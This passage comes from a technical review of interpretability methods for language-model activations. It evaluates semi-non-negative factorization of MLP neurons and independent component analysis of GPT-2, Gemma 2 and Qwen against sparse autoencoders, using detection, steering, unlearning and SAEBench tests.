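and the right-hand side is an equally good factorization, because its scores are still non-negative. Plain NMF would reject it whenever z₂ − z₁ had a negative entry. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives conditions under which a related method recovers the true factors.

The limit on neurons removes some of this freedom. If z₁ and z₂ each use 1% of the neurons with no overlap, z₂ − z₁ uses 2% and exceeds the limit. But if they share most of their neurons with similar weights, the shared part nearly cancels, and the difference may fit within the limit.

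### Fitting the two matrices

The algorithm alternates between the two factors:

1. Fill Z and Y with random values, using only non-negative ones in Y.
2. Hold Y fixed and set Z = AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹. This is the least-squares solution, with a small constant λ to keep the inverse stable.
3. Hold Z fixed and multiply each entry of Y by the matching entry of √(([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y)), where [·]₊ and [·]₋ keep the sizes of a matrix's positive and negative entries and the division is entry by entry.
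4. In each column of Z, keep the largest 1% of entries by absolute value and set the rest to zero.
5. Rescale Y, compensate in Z so that the product stays the same, and return to step 2.

The multiplier in step 3 is above 1 where a higher score would reduce the error and below 1 where a lower score would. It is never negative, so Y stays non-negative.

For GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons, the team kept 5% of the entries instead of 1%. The table compares k, the number of components, with the number of neurons.

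| Model | Neurons per MLP (d) | Neurons per component | k = 100 as a share of d | k = 400 as a share of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 143 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9,216 | 92 | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 154 | 3.3% | 13% |

Shafran and colleagues limit the neurons in each component but do not penalize the number of components active on a token. The uniqueness theorems for recovering an overcomplete dictionary require a different kind of sparsity, with few active features on each input, which would mean few nonzero entries in each column of Y. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* does penalize the scores, as sparse dictionary learning does.

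The limit on neurons assumes that the network writes each feature to a small group of neurons. The method could not represent a feature spread evenly over all of them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests a similar assumption on transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP. With an extra training term that rewarded alignment with a few neurons, 67% of transcoder features had a similarity above 0.6 to a combination of a few neurons. This result supports the assumption only mildly, because the extra term pushed the features toward such combinations.

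### Two hundred sentences

Shafran and colleagues used far less data than is usual for training SAEs. They drew 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public catalog of SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences that strongly exhibited each one. At around 20 tokens per sentence, this gave about 4,000 activation vectors, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for a one-layer model. In Llama, 4,000 vectors can span at most 4,000 of the 14,336 dimensions.

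Shafran and colleagues tried k = 100, 200, 300 and 400. More components usually raised scores on the detection test described below, but lowered them at layer 12 of Gemma. They suggest that k may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts at that layer. If so, the relevant number is probably how many concepts occur in the 200 sentences, which could be far fewer than the layer stores.

### Detecting a concept

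The first test asks whether a component responds to the concept it seems to represent. GPT-4o-mini described each component from the tokens with the highest scores in Y, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five that did not. For each sentence, the team took the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activation vector. The detection score is

log(average over fitting sentences / average over neutral sentences)

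so a positive score means that the component is closer to the sentences that fit.

With k = 100, more than 75% of components scored above zero across the layers and models tested. This is a fairly low bar, because a useless description would score above zero about half the time. One component responded to the word "resonate", another to establishing or implementing something, and another to historical records.

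The scores were comparable to those of public SAEs and sometimes higher. The test may somewhat underestimate the SAEs because it compares activations directly with each SAE direction, whereas an SAE normally measures each feature with a separate encoder and a threshold that removes weak responses.

### Steering as a test

Steering adds a component's direction to the activations while the model generates text, to test whether the component affects what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues prompted Llama and Gemma with "I think that" and steered with one component at a time, at seven strengths in both the positive and the negative direction. They generated eight continuations for each setting, for a total of 112 texts per component.

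GPT-4o-mini rated the texts from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept and, separately, on fluency, using prompts from *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark. The team kept each component's best setting and reported the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is high only if both are. On 50 examples, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings.

The team compared 100 factorization components per layer with three alternatives:

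- 100 randomly chosen atoms from public SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, trained on the output of the MLP.
- All 100 atoms of an SAE that the team trained on the same neurons and the same 200 sentences.
- Difference-in-means directions. For each concept, the team averaged activations over 72 sentences with the concept and 72 without it, and subtracted one average from the other.

The factorization beat both kinds of SAE at every layer tested in both models. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, even though that method is given the target concept. Shafran and colleagues think that difference-in-means also picks up unrelated content in the sentences that contain the concept, especially in early layers. They conclude that the MLP adds contributions from interpretable groups of neurons, and that one neuron can belong to several groups.

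The steering test is partly circular in later layers, where the team described each direction by the tokens it most promotes or suppresses, then checked whether steering moved the text toward that description. A direction could pass by promoting a consistent set of words even if the network never used it to represent anything. The team scored every method this way, so the circularity affects what a high score means more than it affects the ranking.

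### Which SAEs lost

The public SAEs differ from the factorization in several ways at once. They have many thousands of atoms learned from broad text, and they describe the MLP's output, which sums the neurons' contributions. The factorization works on the individual neurons, which have several times as many dimensions as the output. Its components also come from sentences written to exhibit clear concepts, while a random SAE atom might represent something much harder to express in a short continuation.

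Another problem is that Shafran and colleagues sampled atoms at random. This gives a fair estimate of how well a typical atom steers, but someone steering toward a particular concept would choose the best atom for it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that on Gemma 2, discarding atoms that had little of the expected effect on the output raised the success rate, even in later layers. Selecting atoms this way might have made the comparison closer.

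The second SAE matches the factorization in site, data and size, but 200 sentences is unusually little data for an SAE, and training was unstable. Weak sparsity penalties gave dense features, and strong ones left many atoms that were never active. The team trained 252 SAEs and evaluated 2,520 checkpoints to find usable ones, so lack of effort does not explain the weak results. They show that factorization works better than an SAE when there is very little data. The team did not test a large, well-trained SAE on the same neurons.

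Beating SAEs at steering may also be a modest achievement, because *AxBench* found that even simple baselines outperformed them, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) later reported that SAEs can beat such baselines. The result against difference-in-means is therefore more impressive. The team left out PCA and ICA, citing *AxBench* and Cunningham and colleagues as evidence that both methods do worse than SAEs in causal tests, but Cunningham and colleagues' editing experiment did not include ICA.

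### Neurons shared by the days of the week

Shafran and colleagues also looked at how components overlap. In one factorization, seven components corresponded to the days of the week and shared a core set of neurons. The Saturday and Sunday components shared additional neurons, as did the five weekday components.

The team tested these groups in GPT-2 Large by amplifying some neurons and measuring how the logit for each day's name changed. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. Amplifying the shared core raised all seven logits by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by between 0.5 and 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. For example, amplifying Thursday's exclusive neurons raised "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered "Saturday" by 1.7. This is good evidence that the groups have different effects.

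The core and the seven exclusive groups could be eight linearly independent directions in a layer with thousands of dimensions, so shared neurons do not imply superposition.

The team looked for similar structure elsewhere by factorizing the components themselves, using a smaller k each time. Components for single days merged into broader ones, such as the weekend. In a larger test on 873 sentences, an average of 46% of the tokens promoted by specific components in Llama, and 37% in Gemma, were also promoted by the broader component above them. For randomly paired components, the averages were 5% and 0%. Shafran and colleagues call this strong evidence that the hierarchy exists in the network and is not an artifact of factorization. They also think the hierarchy may explain why larger SAEs split one feature into several.

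The random pairing is too weak a control, though. The second factorization fits the broader components to reconstruct the specific ones, so some overlap in their effects is almost guaranteed. A stricter control would group specific components at random and fit a broader component to each group. The weekday experiment is less affected by this problem, but it is a single, carefully chosen example.

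### Chosen concepts and complete lists

None of this contradicts the counting argument, because k was never close to d. Each steering score measures a single direction, as the description scores from 2023 did, so the scores can be excellent even if the method misses most of the layer's features.

Selecting the inputs makes the problem much easier. Suppose a Llama layer stores 20,000 features, but only 300 of them occur in the 200 sentences. The activations are then sums of 300 directions, which can be linearly independent in 14,336 dimensions, even though the full set of 20,000 cannot. Pooling 100 components from each of 200 topics would produce an overcomplete dictionary of 20,000 components, and measuring all of them on ordinary text would bring back the interference that selecting the inputs avoided.

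Factorizing activations from selected inputs can also merge features that always occur together in those inputs, as can happen with a single photograph. A component that combined the topic, vocabulary and style of ten sentences about cooking might steer the model toward cooking better than any single feature would, so good steering does not prove that the method recovered the direction of an individual feature.

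Some tasks require only a good direction for one concept. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tried to erase knowledge of 18 subjects, such as Harry Potter, from Llama and Gemma. For each subject, they factorized MLP activations from 300 Wikipedia sentences about it and 300 unrelated ones, then removed the relevant directions from the weights. They compared this with CRISP, which retrains the model to suppress relevant SAE features. They also tested both methods with added edits to the token embeddings, the vectors the model starts with. The table shows accuracy after erasure on four-option questions, where chance is 25%. Lower accuracy is better on the erased subject, and higher is better on similar subjects.

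| Method | Gemma, erased subject | Gemma, similar subjects | Llama, erased subject | Llama, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization | 43.7% | 69.9% | 43.8% | 75.1% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 70.9% | 36.9% | 76.6% |
| Factorization and embedding edits | 37.7% | 77.8% | 29.1% | 76.4% |
| CRISP and embedding edits | 29.2% | 82.0% | 26.9% | 79.2% |

CRISP erased more than factorization and did slightly less damage to similar subjects, with or without the embedding edits. The two methods also change the weights in different ways, so these results don't compare the directions alone. Factorization did better when the researchers tried to reteach Llama the subject. With embedding edits, accuracy returned to only 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods without them. The embedding edits probably explain much of this difference, since they also made relearning harder after CRISP.

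Semi-non-negative factorization can use more than d components. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, ran it with 6,144 components on a vision model with 768 dimensions. Language-model judges ranked the components the most coherent of any method tested, but the components explained only 57% of the variance, compared with about 90% for the best recent SAEs. A shortage of components cannot be the cause, because 769 well-chosen directions with non-negative scores are enough to reproduce every activation exactly. The optimizer or some further constraint must be responsible.

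Shafran and colleagues left larger values of k to future work, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), systematic comparisons with SAEs at large scale remain limited. For broader coverage, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) turned to a different method in *From Directions to Regions*. They divided the residual stream into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a center and ten local directions, and fitted them to 100 million activations. The centers alone far outnumber the residual stream's dimensions (4,096 in Llama and 2,304 in Gemma). Steering toward a center worked better than steering with an SAE feature in most settings. The method assigns each activation to regions by a nonlinear rule, so the limits on linear readouts do not apply to it.

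## Independent component analysis of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.5

Liu and Han gave ICA a fairer test than it had in 2023 by building a better fitting program and applying it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Most of the components were easy to describe, and they did well on two tests designed for SAEs. This is the strongest recent case for a method limited to d components.

### Getting the optimizer to settle

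FastICA, the usual program for ICA, starts from a rotation of the whitened activations and repeatedly adjusts it to make the scores less Gaussian. After each adjustment, it computes how far each component's direction has moved, ignoring changes of sign. The fit counts as converged only when the largest movement falls below a threshold, here 0.0001.

Language models cause trouble for this procedure in two ways. A few tokens have activation vectors far longer than the rest, which distorts the whitening and the search that follows. And with hundreds of components in a layer, a single one that keeps oscillating makes the whole layer fail. Liu and Han made three repairs:

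1. Divide each activation vector by its length before centering and whitening.
2. If the strict rule fails within the iteration limit, accept the layer when 95% of the components have settled, and mark the others as unstable.
3. If that fails too, fit again with half as many components, and keep halving down to a minimum of 16.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed with the first two repairs.

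| Activations used | Neither repair | Unit length only | 95% rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two repairs together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut total iterations by about a fifth. The third repair is for layers that still fail.

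Convergence means only that the optimizer's solution has stopped changing. The fits converged on nine layers with 1,000 activations, barely more than the layer's 768 dimensions, and a sample that small could hardly determine a rotation with 294,528 angles. Even a million activations give only about three per angle, compared with about 30 in the 2023 fits. A better check would be to fit two separate samples of text and compare the components.

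Dividing by length also has a cost. In the additive model,

x/‖x‖ = W(f/‖x‖)

so the feature directions stay the same, but every feature value is divided by the same number. When one feature is strong, it lengthens x and shrinks the others, so features that were independent no longer are. ICA assumes independence, so this repair makes the optimization easier by making the model slightly wrong.

The third repair seems to have greatly reduced the number of components in the Gemma fits. Liu and Han list 47 randomly chosen components from Gemma's layers, each with its index. If the layers had kept all 2,304 components, about half of the 47 would have indices above 1,152, but none is above 890. From layer 7 to layer 24, none is above 575, as expected if those fits had 576 components, a quarter of d.

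The fits that Liu has released used different settings from those in the paper. Hugging Face's *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* lists the full 768 components in every layer after only 20 iterations, whereas the paper's fits averaged more than 200 iterations per layer. Hugging Face's *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* lists all 2,304 components in every layer after 50 iterations. Neither page reports whether the fits converged, so someone who downloads them may not get the components that the paper evaluates. The paper seems to have no independent replication or published criticism so far.

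### What the annotators could describe

Liu and Han randomly drew 50 stable components from each model to find out whether people could interpret them. An annotator read the examples where each component was most active, wrote a label, and tested the label on new sentences. A GPT-2 component labeled "Gaming language" scored 21.5 on a sentence beginning "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up" and 0.2 on a similar sentence about leaving before dinner.

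The annotators labeled 127 of the 150 components (85%) with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence. They could not interpret the other 8. A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

This is good evidence that most of the stable components respond to something a person can name. It doesn't show that ICA is better than other methods at finding such components, because the annotators did not label SAE atoms, PCA components or random directions in the same way. They also labeled only the end of each component with the strongest score, and the other end may respond to something else.

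A high-confidence label can also describe a mixture. One component in GPT-2's first layer has the high-confidence label "Water, Removed", which looks like two unrelated words sharing a component. The second expert scored this label 8 out of 10 and suggested changing it to "water token", which omits the first annotator's "Removed".

### Heavy tails as a sign of a feature

In this sample, non-Gaussian scores were a good sign of an interpretable component. Of the 150 components, 140 had an excess kurtosis above 1.2, and 126 of those got a high-confidence label, compared with only one of the other ten. This fits the explanation that Cunningham and colleagues suggested in 2023 for ICA's results. The near-Gaussian components may be mixtures of features that have no component of their own, although noise would look the same.

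Heavy tails may partly be a sign that a component depends on little context. For each component, Liu and Han measured how many tokens of context, including the current one, the model needed for the component to become active again. Components with higher kurtosis needed fewer tokens, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Many of them respond to one word or a short phrase, which makes their examples easy to summarize. The annotators classed 54 of the 150 components as mainly responding to particular words. Heap and colleagues found many atoms of this kind in untrained networks, so running ICA on an untrained copy of each model would help show how much of the 85% depends on training.

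Liu and Han also compared the kurtosis of scores along different kinds of direction. Random directions gave nearly Gaussian scores, SAE atoms gave heavier tails, and ICA components gave the heaviest. The SAE result is interesting because SAE training doesn't reward kurtosis. The higher kurtosis of ICA components means less, since ICA searches for non-Gaussian scores directly.

Liu and Han also used different kinds of vector for the two methods. For ICA they used the vectors that compute the scores, but for SAEs they used the atoms, which rebuild the activation. In the earlier example of two features with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), projecting onto the first direction mixes the features, while the readout (1, −1) isolates the first feature. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, the projection has a kurtosis of about 47 and the readout has a kurtosis of 95. An SAE with exactly correct atoms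 would therefore still do worse in this comparison.

ICA looks for heavy tails, which leads it toward rare features. An on/off feature that is active on 0.1% of inputs has a kurtosis of 995, about ten times that of one active on 1%. In a discussion of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, one of the 2023 study's authors doubted that more data would help ICA much, because ICA cannot learn an overcomplete basis and so "has no way of learning rare features". That seems too strong. This constraint limits how many features ICA can separate, not how rare they can be, and the components in Gemma include one for Turkish and one for the citation markers of a particular document format.

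### Predicting topics from a few components

Liu and Han then ran two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. The first is sparse probing, which Korznikov and colleagues also used. Here it measures how accurately the few most relevant components predict a text's topic. Liu and Han treated the positive and negative ends of each ICA component as separate features, so that each end could indicate a different topic.

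ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA when results were averaged over eight data sets and two layers per model. PCA is also limited to d components, so its lower accuracy suggests that non-Gaussian scores are a better guide to useful directions than variance. At layer 12 of Gemma, ICA also beat SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries, so its success is probably not due only to having fewer components.

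Useless features also do fairly well on this test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports an accuracy of 0.858 for five atoms of a public SAE at layer 12 of Gemma, and 0.744 for a version with random weights. Calling a method "competitive" therefore refers to differences within a range of about 0.11. Shuffling the SAE's atoms left the accuracy at 0.857, so accuracy on this test is weak evidence of direction recovery.

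The topics in the test are also broad, such as world news or a person's profession. A few hundred well-chosen components could cover these topics as well as 16,000 atoms do, even if they missed thousands of narrower features.

### Removing a topic

The second test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing a few components affects one topic and leaves others alone:

1. Train a linear classifier for each topic.
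2. Find the N components most closely associated with one topic.
3. Set their scores to zero and rebuild the activations.
4. Subtract the average damage to the other topics' classifiers from the damage to the target topic's classifier.

ICA scored higher than the public SAEs when N was small or moderate, but as N grew, the SAEs caught up and could overtake it. ICA Lens' *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* explains that at N = 500 the edit uses much of ICA's small basis, so it is hard to avoid damaging other topics. A full GPT-2 fit has 1,536 features if both ends of each component are counted, so 500 features are about a third of the ICA basis but under 2% of an SAE with 32,000 atoms.

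The same difference in size may explain much of ICA's lead at small N. An SAE can divide a broad topic among hundreds of narrow atoms, so that removing ten of them would change little. The public SAE at layer 12 of Gemma scores about 0.04 at N = 10 and 0.40 at N = 500. Counting removed components favors the method with fewer and broader ones, whereas counting edits in the 2023 editing experiment favored the SAE because few atoms are active at once. Liu and Han did not include PCA in this test, so we cannot tell whether ICA's lead comes from the directions it finds or from having so few of them. Comparing edits that change the activations by the same amount would be fairer.

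Liu and Han treat this benchmark as only one diagnostic among several. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which they cite, recommends not using it at all. On artificial data with known features, the score at N = 10 had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE's atoms matched the true directions. On Gemma, scores at N = 50 and above fell as the SAEs trained. Scores from repeated runs on the same SAE also varied widely at small N, where ICA has its lead. The paper did not test ICA, but ICA's lead on small edits is clearly weaker evidence than the labels or the sparse probing.

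### How far ICA and SAEs agree

If ICA and an SAE had both found the same feature direction, their two vectors would be nearly parallel. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the public SAE atom with the highest absolute cosine to it. The table shows the lowest, median and highest of these cosines among each model's labeled components, and whether the matching atom was active on the component's strongest example.

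| Model | ICA component | Kurtosis | Cosine with nearest atom | Was the atom active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Water, Removed | 6.7 | 0.10 | No |
| GPT-2 | After | 298 | 0.44 | Yes, the strongest |
| GPT-2 | Conditional repetition | 18 | 0.75 | Yes, 14th strongest |
| Gemma | 71 in No. | 0.5 | 0.09 | No |
| Gemma | Accusation of bad behavior | 4.3 | 0.43 | Yes, 33rd strongest |
| Gemma | Female-centered narrative | 10 | 0.73 | Yes, 3rd strongest |
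| Qwen | Certain name | 1.0 | 0.08 | No |
| Qwen | Study protocol | 46 | 0.42 | Yes, the strongest |
| Qwen | Either/or, whether/or | 5.0 | 0.68 | Yes, 3rd strongest |

Some agreement would occur by chance. Among 32,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the one nearest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. For 16,000 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.09. The lowest matches are therefore no better than chance, but the medians are well above it. However, a cosine of 0.43 is an angle of about 65 degrees, and even the best match here is below the 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues required to count a feature as recovered.

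Either method could be responsible for the mismatch. ICA must return directions that are perpendicular after whitening, but the true feature directions cannot all be perpendicular when n exceeds d. SAEs can also fail, for example by learning atoms that combine or divide features. The "After" component is 64 degrees from its nearest atom, yet that atom was the most active one on the same token, which suggests that both methods can still detect a feature in the same places when their directions differ. This evidence comes from only one token, and comparing the two scores over a large body of text would be more informative.

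The comparison also exposed problems with the public descriptions of SAE atoms. The atom nearest to "Female-centered narrative" was described as "positive affirmations and encouragement", but its activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's interest in books, travel and beauty, 77 when the subject was male, and 41 on a sentence about a man's interest in cars and football. So an SAE atom can also be readable and still respond to a blend of things.

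### What a readable component can be

These results are consistent with the counting argument. Liu and Han state that their method returns at most d components and cannot replace an overcomplete dictionary. They recommend it as a first look that takes few resources. A million activations are enough for a fit, whereas each SAE in Google's Gemma Scope was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

A layer could store many more than d features and still have components that make sense to a person, as 85% of the sampled ones do, because a component can follow a single strong feature with some interference from others. Suppose one feature accounts for 80% of the variance of a component's score and many weak features account for the rest. Almost all the highest scores will come from inputs where the strong feature is on, so an annotator who reads those examples will write a clean label. The interference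 mostly affects the low and middle scores, which the annotators checked only when the pattern was unclear.

A component can also be a broad factor that several narrower features share. In GPT-2's layer 6, a component labeled "Financial" stays active through a sentence about a bank, from "bank" to "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The model might store a feature for finance. It might instead store narrower features whose directions have a part u in common. For two of them,

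f₁(u + v₁) + f₂(u + v₂) = (f₁ + f₂)u + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂

and the right-hand side looks like a general finance feature plus two details. Both sides describe the activation exactly, so reconstruction error cannot decide between them.

Three measurements would help distinguish these cases. The simplest is to sample tokens across the full range of a component's scores, mark which concepts are present in each, and compute how much of the variance each concept explains. If the component is a strong feature with interference, one concept would explain most of the variance and the remainder would have no pattern. If it is a shared factor, several narrower concepts would each explain part of the variance. For components that follow a single word, such as "After", a program could do the marking.

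Kurtosis cannot replace this measurement, because it depends on how a feature's strength varies as well as on how often the feature is on. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) models a feature as usually off, with a Gaussian strength when it is on. Such a feature would have a kurtosis of 297 if it were on for 1% of tokens. A feature with a constant strength when on would have about the same kurtosis if it were on for 0.33% of tokens. A mixture dominated by an even rarer feature could have that kurtosis too.

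To test whether "Financial" is a separate feature, researchers could check whether the component is active on tokens in financial articles where narrower concepts such as "deposit" and "cash" are absent. If the component is only the common part of the features for those concepts, it should be inactive there. If it is still active, the model probably represents the general topic separately, or the researchers have missed a narrower concept.

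A third measurement is to fit ICA again on text with a different mix of topics. A stored feature's direction does not depend on how often the feature occurs, but the direction of a component that mixes several features does depend on how often they occur. In the three-feature layer, removing b turned ICA's estimate of a by 10 degrees. A component that turned like this could not point along the same feature's direction in both fits. This would not prove that n exceeds d, because correlated features could also make a component turn.

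Under *Future projects*, ICA Lens proposes fitting ICA to different collections of text and pooling the components to get past the limit of d. The same fits would also work for this test. Liu's Hugging Face page already lists two such fits for Qwen 3.5 2B, one on general text and one apparently on chat conversations. Only the first is labeled as using the base model, so a difference between them might come from the model as well as the text.
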